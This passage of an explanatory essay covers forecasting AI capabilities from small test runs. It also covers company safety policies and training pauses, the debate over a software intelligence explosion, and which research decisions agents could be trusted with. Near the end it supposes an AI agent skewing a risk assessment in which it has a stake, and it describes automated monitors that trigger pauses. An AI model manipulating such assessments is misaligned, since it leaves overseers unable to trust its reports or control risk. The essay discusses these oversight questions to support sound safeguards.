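Reducing the noise can help more than adding ideas. If the agent tests 20 ideas four times each and the errors are independent, the noise halves and the winner's true gain rises to 0.0066 nats. That is more than the 0.0056 nats from testing 100 ideas once each, and it takes 20% less compute. Repeating tests won't correct a wrong equation, though, so the developer still needs to test the winner at a larger scale.

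This bias will probably matter more as agents make experiments easier to run. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, although its available compute had also grown.

### What the safety rules require

OpenAI also said that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of its agents' output. Those people may still rely on an agent's forecast, so the companies' safety policies matter partly because of the evidence they require. The policies rely mostly on measurements of existing models.

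Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The policy doesn't make a training run conditional on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 commits the company to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risks. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Anthropic can still choose to pause in other cases. Under its earlier policy, it promised adequate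 safeguards whatever competitors did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but that the effect of the change depends on how Anthropic and its competitors act.

Anthropic relies partly on forecasts to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated research. A model can cross it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, and AI's own contribution is a plausible cause. For example, if compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and twice that rate would be an 81-fold gain. A wrong estimate of normal progress could therefore hide an acceleration or suggest one that isn't happening.

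Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra compute. The buffer was meant to leave room for further scaling before a model reached a dangerous capability. In a 2024 review, Anthropic said its techniques couldn't give confident predictions about this buffer, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It judged the risk to be minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. It then replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect capabilities.

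Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release and checks later versions for large changes in capability after post-training. It also sets alert thresholds meant to warn that a model could reach a critical capability before the next assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or change the thresholds.

Under its current framework, Google must adequately secure the weights of a model that reaches a critical capability before developing it further, but safeguards against misuse are required only for external release. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, was stricter on this point. If a model reached a threshold before suitable safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or add other protections. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers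 the current version an improvement overall but says it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

OpenAI's highest capability level, Critical, calls for safeguards during development as well as before release. On August 7, 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might be at this level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1.

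The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls more explicitly for forecasts. Companies that sign the July 2025 version must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, and explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They must also choose trigger points for lighter evaluations during a model's development, such as certain amounts of training compute. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate framework how its practices align with the code.

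### Why measurements still need forecasts

Testing shows what a model can do today, but the developer still has to judge what a larger model could do before the next test. Suppose safeguards must be ready before a model reaches 50% accuracy on a dangerous task, and the developer tests models each time compute grows fourfold. Under the re-estimated law, a model that will reach a loss of 2 at the next test has a loss of about 2.051 now.

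That model already scores 45% on the gradual task from the earlier example and 11% on the steep one. A 30% alert threshold would therefore give enough warning on the gradual task but could give none on the steep one. The developer can't choose a safe threshold without predicting how quickly accuracy will rise. More frequent tests make this easier, because the model changes less between them.

Preparing late can disrupt research, as happened with Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused on August 18 while the company moved them to more secure systems. The paper gives no earlier forecast of Astra's cyber abilities, so the delay isn't evidence that a forecast was wrong. But an accurate early forecast could have given OpenAI time to prepare the secure systems before it needed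 them.

### Slowing down for safety

OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behavior and test its safeguards. This is another extrapolation from small runs to a large one, but it predicts the model's behavior rather than its loss. Good behavior in smaller runs is encouraging, but nobody has shown that behavior changes with scale as regularly as loss does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible sudden changes in capabilities and behavioral tendencies with scale as a limitation of its risk assessment.

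OpenAI has since argued for stricter requirements. Its September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term goal, partly because new behavior can emerge at each level of capability.

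Anthropic went further by delaying pretraining itself. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. No safety incident had prompted the decision.

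To make this decision, Anthropic only had to judge that the next model would need better protection than the company could provide at the time. It didn't need a precise forecast of the model's loss to do so. Such a judgment is less sensitive to small forecasting errors than a plan to start training as soon as a predicted score falls below some limit. If the model turns out weaker than expected, Anthropic will have lost some time unnecessarily. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

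When a run is delayed, its chips can be reassigned to other models. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the share of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but OpenAI assigned more GPUs to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Pausing one run therefore wastes less compute, but it may also do little to slow research as a whole.

Voluntary delays also depend on each company's judgment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2026), called earlier slowdowns a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier." *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with independent audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.

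### Would compute limit self-accelerating research?

Some researchers expect AI agents to improve training algorithms so quickly that AI progress speeds up even without more hardware. This is a software intelligence explosion. Whether it can happen depends on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. Many models of the process describe this with a number, r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

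In these models, r above 1 means that each improvement helps produce the next one fast enough for progress to accelerate. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

Critics, including writers at Epoch AI, argue that past data make r look too high. Some improvements save a larger share of compute in larger runs, as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers did. Developers discovered many algorithms at a small scale and then used them with far more compute. In an explosion driven by software alone, compute would stay roughly constant, so new algorithms wouldn't gain this extra efficiency.

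Davidson agrees with the direction of this argument but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months or every year, and compute doesn't grow enormously between comparisons.

Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2026. With the 2025 algorithms, matching the newer model would have taken 10²⁶ FLOPs, so the new algorithms appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of extra compute, the company can ask how well the 2026 algorithms would do with only 10²⁵ FLOPs. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match that result, the corrected gain is a factor of 2.5.

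The growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the gain, so this correction lowers r by about 24%. An estimate of 1.5 would fall to 1.14, which still implies an explosion, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.91, which does not. If the company measured progress every four months and the algorithms' advantage grew steadily with the logarithm of compute, the correction would be only about 10%, and the estimate of 1.2 would remain above 1.

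The dispute therefore depends on facts that outsiders don't have. Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress. A single algorithm whose benefit depends strongly on scale could also make the correction much larger. Davidson asks companies to publish the measurements needed to settle the question.

Compute could also limit progress in a separate way. Agents may produce ideas quickly, but someone still has to find out which ones work in large models. The compute for one target run can test 1,000 ideas if each reliable test takes 0.1% of it, but only ten if each takes 10%. Correcting past efficiency gains doesn't remove this limit. Agents that extrapolated well from small experiments would weaken it, so better forecasts could also make AI development harder to slow down.

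### Which decisions agents could make

How much a developer can delegate depends on the cost of a mistake and on whether anyone will notice it in time.

| Decision | Likely cost of a mistake | Reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next pilot run | A tiny share of the target's compute | The agent decides within a fixed total budget |
| Reject an idea | Usually small, but hard to notice | The agent decides, and people retest a random sample of rejected ideas |
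| Pause a run that looks dangerous | A delay | The agent can pause it, but a person decides whether to restart |
| Start the target run | Up to the whole compute budget | A person decides after larger test runs |
| Weaken safeguards because the model should be less capable | Possibly severe and irreversible | A person decides after testing the model itself |

The same reasoning shows when test runs are worthwhile. In the earlier example, they took 11% of the target run's compute. If a fraction p of the agent's forecasts would lead to a wasted run and the tests catch a fraction q of those, the tests save p × q of a target run's compute on average. They save more compute than they use when p × q is greater than 0.11.

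If 30% of forecasts would waste a run, the tests need to catch only 37% of the bad ones to save as much compute as they use. If 5% would waste a run, the full set of tests would use more compute than it saved, even if it caught every bad forecast. A single test using 1% of the target run's compute would still save more than it used if it caught more than a fifth of the bad forecasts. Agents failed on almost a third of attempts in SLDBench v2 when they chose their own runs, but those tasks were unusually hard. A developer should therefore estimate the share of bad forecasts from its own past runs. This calculation covers only wasted compute, and a risk of serious harm can justify much more testing.

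OpenAI's automated monitors can already trigger a pause by sending the highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule suits cases where a needless pause does much less harm than a missed danger.

Letting an agent decide that a model is too weak to need stronger safeguards would be much riskier. An agent with a stake in the answer might skew it. In its policy, Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence when AI systems could have manipulated a risk assessment. The developer can measure the finished model for itself before relaxing any protection.
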